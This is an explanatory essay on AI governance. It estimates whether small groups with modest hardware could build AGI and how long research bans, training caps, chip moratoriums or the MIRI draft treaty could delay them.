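Training an AI system is closer to chemistry, as Danzig describes it, than to biology. A program that works on one computer will usually work on another of the same kind, and running it takes no special manual skill. Another group with the same chips can run the training code for Olmo 3 instead of working from a description of how its developers trained it. While the Soviet Union got a sketch of a bomb, someone who downloads a model's released weights gets the finished product. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which compares AI chips to uranium, acknowledges that the spread of nuclear weapons has no obvious equivalent to this. It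 also notes that design information has often not been enough for a country to get the bomb.

AI builders can also find out quickly whether something works. Bomb designers learned from explosions, and Dennis reports that 10 to 30 percent of American nuclear tests checked the computer programs instead of a particular weapon. Even then, designers were often happy if a result came within 25 percent of the prediction. The cult's biologists apparently didn't know their toxin was harmless when they sprayed it. Someone training a small language model can measure its loss within minutes, change a setting and try again the same afternoon. They can therefore learn by practice much of the skill that others haven't written down.

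This advantage shrinks as the training run grows, because a small group can't repeat a long run many times and small tests can be misleading. Experienced engineers also know to watch for problems like the rounding one DeepSeek had, which a newcomer might discover only after it has ruined a run.

How much unwritten knowledge matters for AI depends on what kind it is. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three forms, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) applies to people who might misuse open-weight models. One is "somatic" knowledge, or bodily skill, which programmers hardly need. Another is "weak" tacit knowledge, which people could write down but haven't, either because they never bothered or because they want to keep it secret. Many of the leading companies' training methods are of this kind, and a single leak or a former employee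 could make them public. Similarly, in the 1930s, the inventors of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, published many papers about it, but other laboratories often couldn't build one until they hired somebody who had worked with the inventors at Berkeley. A small group that hired an engineer from a leading AI company might benefit in the same way, although it would no longer be working only from public knowledge.

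"Communal" knowledge belongs to a group of experts and is harder to leak. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Collins and Thorne's argument that scientists learn which papers to take seriously by talking in small, closed circles, and that language models can't currently access those conversations. This would help explain why the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were so much better at engineering than at research. The agents are doing for AI engineering what the PCR machine did for copying DNA. An isolated group would still lack experienced colleagues to tell it that an idea isn't worth pursuing. That may matter less if Byrnes is right that most such experts are pursuing the wrong method.

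Chips are AI's closest equivalent to the bomb's fissile material. If AGI needs a training run as large as Grok 4's, a group with a perfect design would be like the three physicists, who had a plausible plan but no way to carry it out. If a gaming card or a small server is enough, the comparison breaks down, because the group could buy the hardware in a shop and most of the work would be in the design. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden apparently designed their bomb in under two person-years.

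But the Livermore three were redesigning something that already existed. Twenty years of literature contained the science they needed, and they knew the problem had a solution. A group looking for Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm has neither advantage, so its position is more like that of the physicists of the 1930s. The experiment is better evidence about what small groups could do after somebody else has built AGI and outsiders know roughly how it works. Even if the company that built it kept every detail secret, people would know that AGI is possible.

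MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea might apply to AI too, if governments stopped large training runs until the engineers who know how to manage them retired. The papers, code and downloaded models would remain, and anyone could keep practicing on small machines. People would mainly lose the skill of keeping tens of thousands of chips working together, which a group in a basement doesn't need.

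## What would a ban on AI research forbid, and could it be enforced?

If governments stopped only the large training runs, a small group could go on looking for a method that doesn't need one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares therefore argue for banning the research as well in *Why a research ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that a single 2017 paper, which described the Transformer, made it practical to train useful AI on specialized chips. If another discovery made it possible to train powerful AI on consumer hardware, controls on data centers would no longer cover everyone who could build it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that any measures strict enough to work would then be onerous and would fail sooner.

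The most detailed plan for such a ban comes from MIRI, where both men work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty is mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. But the team wants to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, so the treaty matters for basement AGI too.

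Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They propose it anyway, mainly because the largest cluster that governments can safely ignore shrinks as AI needs less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, so does the size of that cluster. Their treaty would start by ignoring clusters of up to 16 H100s, but at that rate the limit would have to be about one RTX 5090 after four years. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once. A new kind of AI might even need so little computing power that a training cap wouldn't restrain it.

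### What the MIRI draft would prohibit

The draft limits both training runs and the chips that people can keep without supervision.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP or more, up to those caps | Needs approval and monitoring |
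| Training with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Needs no approval |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips | Only in a registered, monitored facility |
| Running existing models | Allowed |

The cap is low enough that Olmo 3's pretraining run would have slightly exceeded it, and so would the training of 50 to 100 other models that existed by mid-2025. Anyone planning a run that needs approval would have to show officials all the code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Officials could change the limits later or make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

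Owners of large clusters would have 120 days to register them. Chips count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, exchange data quickly or work on the same job, so a group couldn't get around the rule by spreading 100 H100s over several houses to train one model. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because that many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own them. They also think governments could probably locate 10,000 chips in one place fairly easily but might struggle to find fewer than 100.

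A basement group would stay within the limit. The eight-H100 server is half of what the draft allows, and the two servers that can hold the best open models are exactly at the limit. By the paper's figures, 16 H100s could perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. A group that did this in secret would break the law, but no inspector would be monitoring its chips. If Byrnes's lowest estimate of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP is right, the training run wouldn't need permission, and the restrictions on research would be the group's only legal obstacle.

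The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- Training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.
- Ways to train a model across scattered computers, outside monitored facilities, or to evade the training limits.
- Better ways to manufacture AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international technical body would decide which of this work governments should monitor and which they should prohibit. Nobody could fund, host, teach or publish the prohibited part. Work on particular applications would stay legal, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks, as long as it didn't advance general ability.

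Some of the small projects in the earlier sections would be hard to classify. The Tiny Recursive Model needed at most 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, so none of the training limits would apply to it. It solves one kind of puzzle at a time, which makes it look like a narrow application, but somebody could try the same idea in a general system. Gundlach and colleagues only measured which past discoveries had saved computing power, but their results would help anyone looking for the next one.

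A law can work even if its boundaries are vague. Courts regularly decide what a killer intended, which is no easier to observe than whether a programmer was trying to build AGI. But researchers who can't tell what is legal will probably avoid whole subjects to be safe. That is one of the ban's drawbacks for everyone except its supporters, who may see it as an advantage.

### Keeping track of researchers

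Under the draft, each country would have an agency that knows the researchers working near the restricted areas, tells them what is restricted, and punishes violations. Someone who made a forbidden discovery by accident could report it through a secure channel. To check on each other, the United States and China could interview former restricted researchers, track where they work now, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum.

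This is practical only if there are few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and probably millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

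A list of 5,000 company researchers might be enough to prevent the next frontier language model. It would be less useful against a surprise from outside those companies, such as AlexNet or the Tiny Recursive Model, whose developers probably wouldn't have been on the list.

Aaron Scher, the MIRI draft's first author, gave a talk on an earlier version, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), in which he called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. He described the interviews, auditors and whistleblowers as a "kitchen sink approach" and said he wasn't sure it would all work.

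### Why a ban might work anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop people from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through an underground network. They still expect a ban on publishing new AI algorithms to slow research a lot, because most people don't do extremely illegal things that bring international police and intelligence agencies after them. They write that the ban would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations. Those agencies could then deal with the rest.

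The 99.9 percent is a guess, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no data for it. The size of the other 0.1 percent depends on which people they are counting. It would be five of the 5,000 company researchers, 70 of the conference attendees, or 10,000 of the ten million people with basic knowledge, though very few of those 10,000 could make an important discovery. Even five people could be too many if AGI needs one idea, but if it needs thousands of improvements, a much less effective ban might be enough, because the people who defied it couldn't make all the improvements themselves.

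Losing money and publications may deter researchers more than the fear of prison. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by cutting off funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed. A person who carried on in secret would have no salary for the work, no conferences and few experienced colleagues to point out mistakes. A ban would also cut off the new papers that small teams rely on, even if nobody was ever caught breaking it.

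Earlier attempts to restrain research had mixed results. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. In 1994, governments set up a center that kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work. Until 1996, the United States restricted the export of strong encryption by classing it as a military item, but programmers spread it around the world anyway.

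Many of those programmers thought encryption was good for people, so they felt little guilt about breaking the rules. An AI ban could have the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a ban to work much better if people widely understand that the research could kill everyone, but many AI researchers don't believe it could. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at top AI conferences. In it, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at everything, and the rest thought the chance was smaller.

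### Toy models and methods nobody has found yet

Byrnes expects progress toward brain-like AGI to come from experiments with toy models, which need little equipment. A student testing a learning rule on a small network could be trying to understand the cortex or to build AGI, and the experiment would look the same either way. Scher and colleagues concede that work on a different kind of AI "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware", which is almost exactly what a basement group would have.

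The draft would let officials restrict brain-inspired AI, or even the mapping of the brain's wiring, if that work seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could extend the restrictions immediately for 30 days. But Byrnes thinks the crucial method will seem irrelevant until two years or less before superintelligence. If so, officials would have to restrict a large part of neuroscience with little evidence that it was dangerous, or hope to notice the danger in time.

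Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to use the method once it is known. If there were 20,000 of them and a ban deterred 99.9 percent, 20 would remain. A supporter of a ban could answer that it has to work earlier, by preventing the discovery or at least its publication. That is a reasonable answer to Byrnes, because he thinks most of the work comes before the method looks promising. The people doing that work mostly publish openly and don't want to build anything dangerous, so they are the most likely to obey a law. But the law would have to cover their work while it still looked like ordinary science.

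AI agents create another gap. The draft leaves small clusters free to run existing models because, as of August 2025, it wasn't obvious that those models could speed up AI research much. That assumption is weaker now that METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speedup to AI. Under the draft's limits, a group with 16 H100s could run one of the best open models without telling anyone and have it work on forbidden research.

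### Secret government programs

A ban could also fail because a government breaks it. In his talk, Scher describes how the United States and China might each hide some chips before inspectors arrive and recruit a few top scientists for a secret project. Neither could easily prove it wasn't doing this. Barnett adds that governments might be unwilling to open military data centers and classified research programs to a rival even if they had nothing to hide.

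Large secret projects would be easier to detect than small ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with around 10,000 H100s from their size and electricity use. Barnett notes that a government might have trouble recruiting leading researchers without anyone noticing. There is also a precedent for intrusive inspections in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other check their nuclear forces despite deep distrust.

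The draft's inspection rules look too weak to catch a determined cheat. A country that suspects a secret site can request an inspection, but the agreement's Executive Council has to approve it unanimously. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. The draft also allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any country. That might be enough to check suspected data centers, but it's too few to search for basement projects.

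Secret state programs matter for small groups because their findings can leak. If a government lab found an efficient method, a defector or a thief could pass it to an isolated group that couldn't have found it alone. Other countries might also abandon the ban once they suspected a rival of cheating, and open research would then resume.

### Free speech and surveillance

A ban on publishing algorithms would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it. In 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this "born secret" rule is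 constitutional. Scher says that a later encryption case, often cited to show that computer code is protected speech, also ended without a strongly binding precedent.

A ban on AI research would be less normal than the nuclear comparison suggests. Few people need to know how to design a nuclear bomb, while millions study or use machine learning. Agencies would have to follow people's careers and question them about their work, and officials could abuse that power. A government might label a critic's research dangerous, or forbid its rivals' work while continuing its own.

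Scher and colleagues admit that some parts of their plan could help an authoritarian government. They propose limiting this danger through narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control. They also argue that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence if its developers managed to make it obedient. This is a serious argument against racing to build superintelligence, but a less convincing one for banning research, since a training cap alone might also prevent the race for a while, with much less surveillance of individuals.

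Their better reply is that a training cap alone would eventually lead to more surveillance. If algorithms kept improving, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, and in the end home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. So a research ban might protect privacy in the long run, but only if it greatly slows secret research. If it doesn't, people could end up with both kinds of surveillance.

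### Lost benefits and safety research

The draft would let people keep using existing models and improving narrow ones, but people would lose whatever better general models could do, which might include a lot of useful science and mathematics. Scher and colleagues also expect losses for industry and financial markets, and acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI. They accept these losses because they think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is too high. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000, or expects AI to save many lives soon, could reasonably weigh the losses differently.

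The effect on safety research is harder to judge because safety work often makes AI more useful. Paul Christiano and his colleagues developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want. The method, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, also made modern chatbots possible. Under a research ban, officials would have to decide in advance whether to allow a method like that.

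The treaty has to allow some safety research, because one of the suggested conditions for lifting the ban is that researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for safety evaluations, and researchers could continue to study existing models. But they couldn't study safety problems that appear only in more capable systems, so they might have to end the ban with less evidence than they wanted.

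### Which failures can governments reverse?

Barnett examined 15 developments that could make a regime like MIRI's unworkable, and judged how hard it would be to reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or big gains from running models for longer; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can operate and spread by itself |
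| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; better training across scattered computers; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

These ratings are Barnett's judgments, but the pattern makes sense. Governments can change their policies, and with enough effort they could find many of the missing chips, but they can't withdraw a published algorithm or model. Barnett rates failed research restrictions as only difficult to reverse, but he considers the more efficient algorithms they would allow almost impossible to undo.

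He also thinks nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return is, so he recommends that governments act early. But acting before the danger is clear means restricting people for a threat that may not exist. His immediate proposals are fairly mild. He wants governments to track chips, develop ways to monitor their use, and require AI companies to report what their models can do. He also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centers instead. That limit would affect a basement group the most, although the group could still buy gaming cards.

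### Where governments and companies stand in late 2026

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Senator Bernie Sanders later became the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on September 23, 2026.

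The bill would cover AGI, by most definitions, as well as superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the penalties of up to 20 years in prison could apply to "unaffiliated individuals" as well as company executives, so people in a basement wouldn't be exempt.

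The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has set safety rules. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that this pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would take the eight-H100 server about a century. Only the permanent ban would therefore affect a small group. That ban would forbid building a certain kind of system, which doesn't clearly cover publishing a cheaper way to train models, and a court might have to decide how early in a project "development" begins.

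Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. But Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. It would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI.

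Other American measures restrict data centers and would not stop anyone from doing research at home. Sanders also introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 to halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. Landes counts about 33 local ballot measures restricting data centers that voters passed in November, mostly because of concerns about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

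The leading companies mostly talk about "pacing" AI, which means controlling how quickly the most capable models improve. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has published a second essay on the subject, with five things he wants in AI legislation, and that OpenAI has proposed using its pretraining scores to measure progress. TechRadar notes that OpenAI has described gradually raising limits on intelligence as safety methods improve, which assumes that research will continue, while Sanders wants a permanent prohibition.

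Christiano, who is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, also argues for slowing down in his November lectures. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarizes his view that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later when it matters most. He recommends transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, and warns that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he says there is "really no evidence" that progress will slow within the next four years.

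Pacing could reduce the danger from the largest companies but do little about small groups. It might even help them catch up, since it would hold back the biggest models without stopping anyone from publishing cheaper training methods.

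## How long could a ban keep AGI out of reach?

How long a ban could delay a small group depends on what the group still needs. If it needs large training runs to become affordable, the delay depends on how fast chips and methods improve. If it needs somebody to discover a new kind of AI, the delay depends on how many people are looking and how lucky they are. In both cases, simple arithmetic with assumed rates can help compare policies, but it can't forecast a date.

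### If AGI comes from today's methods

Suppose AGI needs G times as much computation as a group can do in a year, and better chips and better methods together shrink this gap by a factor of r every year. The gap closes after t years, when r<sup>t</sup> = G. Solving for t gives:

years = ln G ÷ ln r

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For the eight-H100 server and a training run the size of Grok 4's, G is about 5,000. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year and research cuts the requirement threefold, r is 3.9:

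ln 5,000 ÷ ln 3.9 = 8.52 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 6 years

The same formula gives the waits under other policies.

| Research | Chips | Years to close a 5,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at 60 times a year | Improve 1.3 times a year | 2 |
| Continues at 3 times a year | Improve 1.3 times a year | 6 |
| Continues at 3 times a year | Stop improving | 8 |
| Continues in secret at a tenth of the 3-times rate | Improve 1.3 times a year | 23 |
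| Stops entirely | Improve 1.3 times a year | 32 |
| Stops entirely | Stop improving | The gap never closes |

"A tenth of the rate" means secret researchers take ten years to achieve what an open field achieves in one, so the requirement falls by a factor of 3<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.12, each year.

At these rates, methods improve much faster than chips, so stopping research would delay AGI far more than stopping chip progress. But a research ban has to work very well to achieve the full delay. Secret research at only a tenth of the old speed would shorten the wait by nine years, as would a single leak that cut the cost of training to a tenth.

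The 32-year wait also depends on how fast hardware improves. If it improved by 50 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for Nvidia's flagship chips, the wait would be 21 years. If ten groups with similar servers trained one model together without losing efficiency, they would wait 24 years instead of 32. Scher and Thiergart list better algorithms and advances in training across scattered computers among the core difficulties in verifying a limit on AI training.

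After the wait, the group could do the equivalent of Grok 4's training run in a year. That run is the largest with a public estimate, but it may fall well short of AGI. If AGI needs 100 times more compute, the wait with research stopped grows from 32 years to 50.

Methods have also improved since xAI trained Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 is about as good, and the gap for it is only 58-fold. Better chips alone would close that gap in about 15 years, though the group could download the model instead of training it.

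### If someone has to discover a cheap method

Byrnes expects AGI to come from a method that nobody has found yet and that a small server could train. Hardware then hardly matters. If the chance of someone discovering the method is p each year, the chance of a discovery within t years is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>t</sup>

At 4 percent a year, the chance over 20 years is 56 percent. If a ban cut the yearly chance to 0.4 percent, the chance over 20 years would be 8 percent.

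Both rates are illustrations, though 4 percent is close to what Byrnes seems to expect. It gives even odds of a discovery within 17 years, and in 2025 he guessed that the new kind of AI would arrive in 5 to 25 years. There is less support for the tenfold reduction. A ban that only halved the yearly chance, to 2 percent, would leave a 33 percent chance of a discovery over 20 years.

The yearly chance probably wouldn't stay constant either. Computing power for experiments gets cheaper, and neuroscientists would keep learning about the brain unless the ban covered them too. But fewer students would learn the field.

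A ban that delays the discovery does little once somebody has made it. Byrnes estimates that an eight-H100 server could do the training in four days to a year. A law-abiding discoverer might tell only the authorities, which would keep the method secret for a while. But a single leak would make it available to thousands of groups, and they wouldn't have to wait for better chips. With today's methods, by contrast, a leak shortens the wait by some years and governments can still respond.

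### How much computing power do discoveries take?

Governments could try to slow research by limiting the chips researchers can use. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, checked how well this would have worked in the past. He listed 36 improvements to pretraining that went into two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he went back to the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used in its experiments, and worked out the combined speed of the chips. He then counted how many of the improvements would have been possible under different limits.

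About half of the algorithmic advances Barnett studied would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Capping total operations at the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would also have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The two discoveries that Gundlach and colleagues found most important required very different amounts of compute. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on one machine with eight older chips, and an RTX 5090 could do that much in under six days. The experiments behind the Chinchilla rule took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which would take the eight-H100 server a year.

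Barnett's list also shows that the MIRI draft's training limits would do little to restrict research. For 24 of the 36 improvements, the experiments took less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in total, and the draft would let anyone use that much in a single training run without approval. Nine of those 24 needed almost no training, because most were faster ways to do the same arithmetic. A small group in a basement still couldn't have developed some of the nine, because testing them took hardware as fast as hundreds of H100s.

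The result for eight H100s may overstate what small groups could do. Barnett couldn't determine the hardware for 13 of the 36 improvements, and ten of those 13 took more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so their developers probably had large clusters. Papers also leave out most failed experiments, and the later tests that showed an idea still worked at full scale often appeared elsewhere. But researchers with fewer chips would waste less computation by stopping unpromising experiments earlier, and they would look for methods that suit the small machines a basement group could use.

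Research is also taking more computation. Among the improvements that needed a substantial amount, the amount grew about 2.5-fold each year. Barnett calculates that if the trends continue, a typical discovery in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A limit of eight chips would then block far more than half of new discoveries, at least for language models.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie progress more closely to computing power. They model the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and they assume that investment in computing power also produces better algorithms. A slowdown in computing power therefore delays progress both by limiting the size of training runs and by slowing research. This is compatible with Barnett's result, because he asked what would have been within a single team's means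 and they modeled the whole field. But because their model assumes that algorithms depend on computing power and rules out rapid progress from software alone, it is weak evidence about whether a few people with one server could keep making discoveries.

### Would a training cap be enough?

If developers can't train larger models, algorithmic improvements that save the most on large training runs lose much of their value. For this reason, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that a training cap without a research ban would last longer than MIRI assumes.

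Forethought, a research organization, uses estimates from Gundlach and colleagues. Efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 at the amounts of training compute developers had, doubling roughly every 7 months. With training compute fixed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from switching from LSTMs to Transformers.

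MIRI's case for banning research relies on the requirement falling threefold a year. If it instead halves every 13 months, it falls only about 1.9-fold a year, and the basement server's wait in the first calculation grows from 6 years to 9, even if research stays legal. The wait would be longer still if nobody found another improvement as large as the Transformer, and could approach the 32 years expected if research stopped entirely.

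A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six of the more than 40 innovations the field has produced. If many of the others save computing power at every scale, progress under a cap would be faster than Forethought expects. Forethought also relies on measurements of pretraining. It suspects that reinforcement learning works poorly on small models too, but acknowledges the evidence isn't conclusive.

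The Transformer is evidence against relying on a cap alone, because its inventors needed so little computation that no proposed cap would have stopped them. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that it was already about 91 times as computationally efficient as LSTMs at the size of the original experiments. A training cap would have limited the greater savings possible on larger runs, but somebody could still have discovered and published the Transformer. Forethought therefore gives a good reason to expect slower progress under a cap, but not that every important discovery will need a large cluster.

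### AI 2040

The best-known alternative to MIRI's plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which would slow research into better methods but let training runs keep growing. It recommends, but does not predict, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write parts of the plan, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, find about 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to data centers that each side can inspect. They would then raise the limits on AI's abilities together and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI would be about as capable as the best human experts. According to Forethought, the largest training runs would grow from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>32</sup> by 2035.

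Forethought thinks holding back research would be hard while training runs grow this much. Large runs make good methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a clumsy version would have beaten an LSTM perhaps 100-fold, so someone would soon have noticed. Larger runs also make new kinds of improvement possible. An idea that would save a factor of 3 today might save a factor of 100 if someone first tried it on a much larger run, so a delay could turn gradual progress into a sudden jump.

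That objection mostly concerns large developers, since a basement group can't use methods that only help on an enormous cluster. A bigger concern with small groups is that AI 2040 would make all legal AI research public. If a legal project found a method that works on eight chips, everyone would have it. In Byrnes's scenario, AI 2040 could therefore offer less protection than MIRI's plan, which would forbid publishing such a method.

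Defenders of AI 2040 think this is unlikely. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of them writes that huge improvements that work with little computing power seem to have been rare. That record supports a low yearly chance of discovery, but it comes from decades when computing power cost far more. The commenter also acknowledges that advances in neuroscience might help.

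Alexander accepts that the deal couldn't last forever. He expects chips and algorithms to improve until a dangerous AI needs only "academic-grade hardware", and inspectors couldn't find every hidden machine of that size. He thinks slowing this down would take fairly modest measures, but stopping it might take authoritarian ones. The goal in the scenario is therefore to make AI safe before then, which he says means "before a few decades are up".

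A ban might collapse sooner for political reasons. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, while the START treaties lasted a few decades before the final one expired in 2026. In the same discussion of the plan, another defender estimates a 50 percent chance that the planned deal would collapse or seriously weaken by 2040, and about a 10 percent chance that a secret project would reach the level of top experts undetected by then. If a research ban had the same even odds of surviving each decade, it would have about an 11 percent chance of lasting the 32 years in the first calculation.

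### Stopping chip production

A halt to making new AI chips might remove the need to control research. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe such a moratorium as one of several possible plans. Advanced chips come from a few dozen factories that are expensive, fragile and hard to hide, so rival countries could check that production had stopped without inspecting anyone's research. The paper treats covering existing chips and algorithmic research as "helpful extensions" of the plan, but concludes that these "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades".

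The paper doesn't calculate how long the delay would be, but it says the moratorium's effectiveness depends on governments acting soon, before companies have built the computing power that dangerous AI needs. For a basement group, the first calculation gives only 8 years if chips stop improving and the yearly gain from research stays at 3 times. The gap would stay open for 25 years only if that gain were no more than about 1.4 times. Byrnes's estimate of 1.3 times for core learning algorithms is below that limit, but Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57 times for small runs is above it.

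Based on Whitfill and colleagues' model, the moratorium might itself slow research enough to keep AGI out of reach. It would do much less against a method that needs little computing power, because people could use the chips and gaming cards they already own.

Barnett and colleagues do include a research ban in another of their plans, for governments that act only after AI has become very advanced and caused substantial harm. By then, small amounts of computing power might already be dangerous. Scher and Abecassis also proposed a research ban in the MIRI draft. So even people who think halting chip production could by itself delay AGI by decades don't rely on it in every case.

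### The assumption that matters most

The biggest uncertainty is how much computing power AGI needs. The next table shows the wait for the eight-H100 server, assuming chips improve by a factor of 1.3 each year.

| Training compute AGI needs | Research continues at 3 times a year | Research continues in secret at a tenth of that rate | Research stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP or less, as Byrnes expects | No wait | No wait | No wait |
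| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the lifetime figure | 2 years | 6 years | 9 years |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, like Grok 4 | 6 years | 23 years | 32 years |
| 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, 100 times Grok 4 | 10 years | 35 years | 50 years |

These waits apply only if the group already knows a method that works. In the first two rows, nobody knows such a method, so the group would also have to wait for a discovery.

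If AGI needs a training run at least as large as Grok 4's, a research ban could delay a small group by decades, and governments would have years to notice that chips were getting close to making such a run possible for one. If there is a method that needs little compute, a training cap or a halt to chip production would cause almost no delay for a small group, except by slowing the search for that method. A research ban could still help a great deal by keeping people from finding or publishing it. But nobody could calculate how long that would last, because it would depend on when somebody had the right idea and whether they kept it to themselves.
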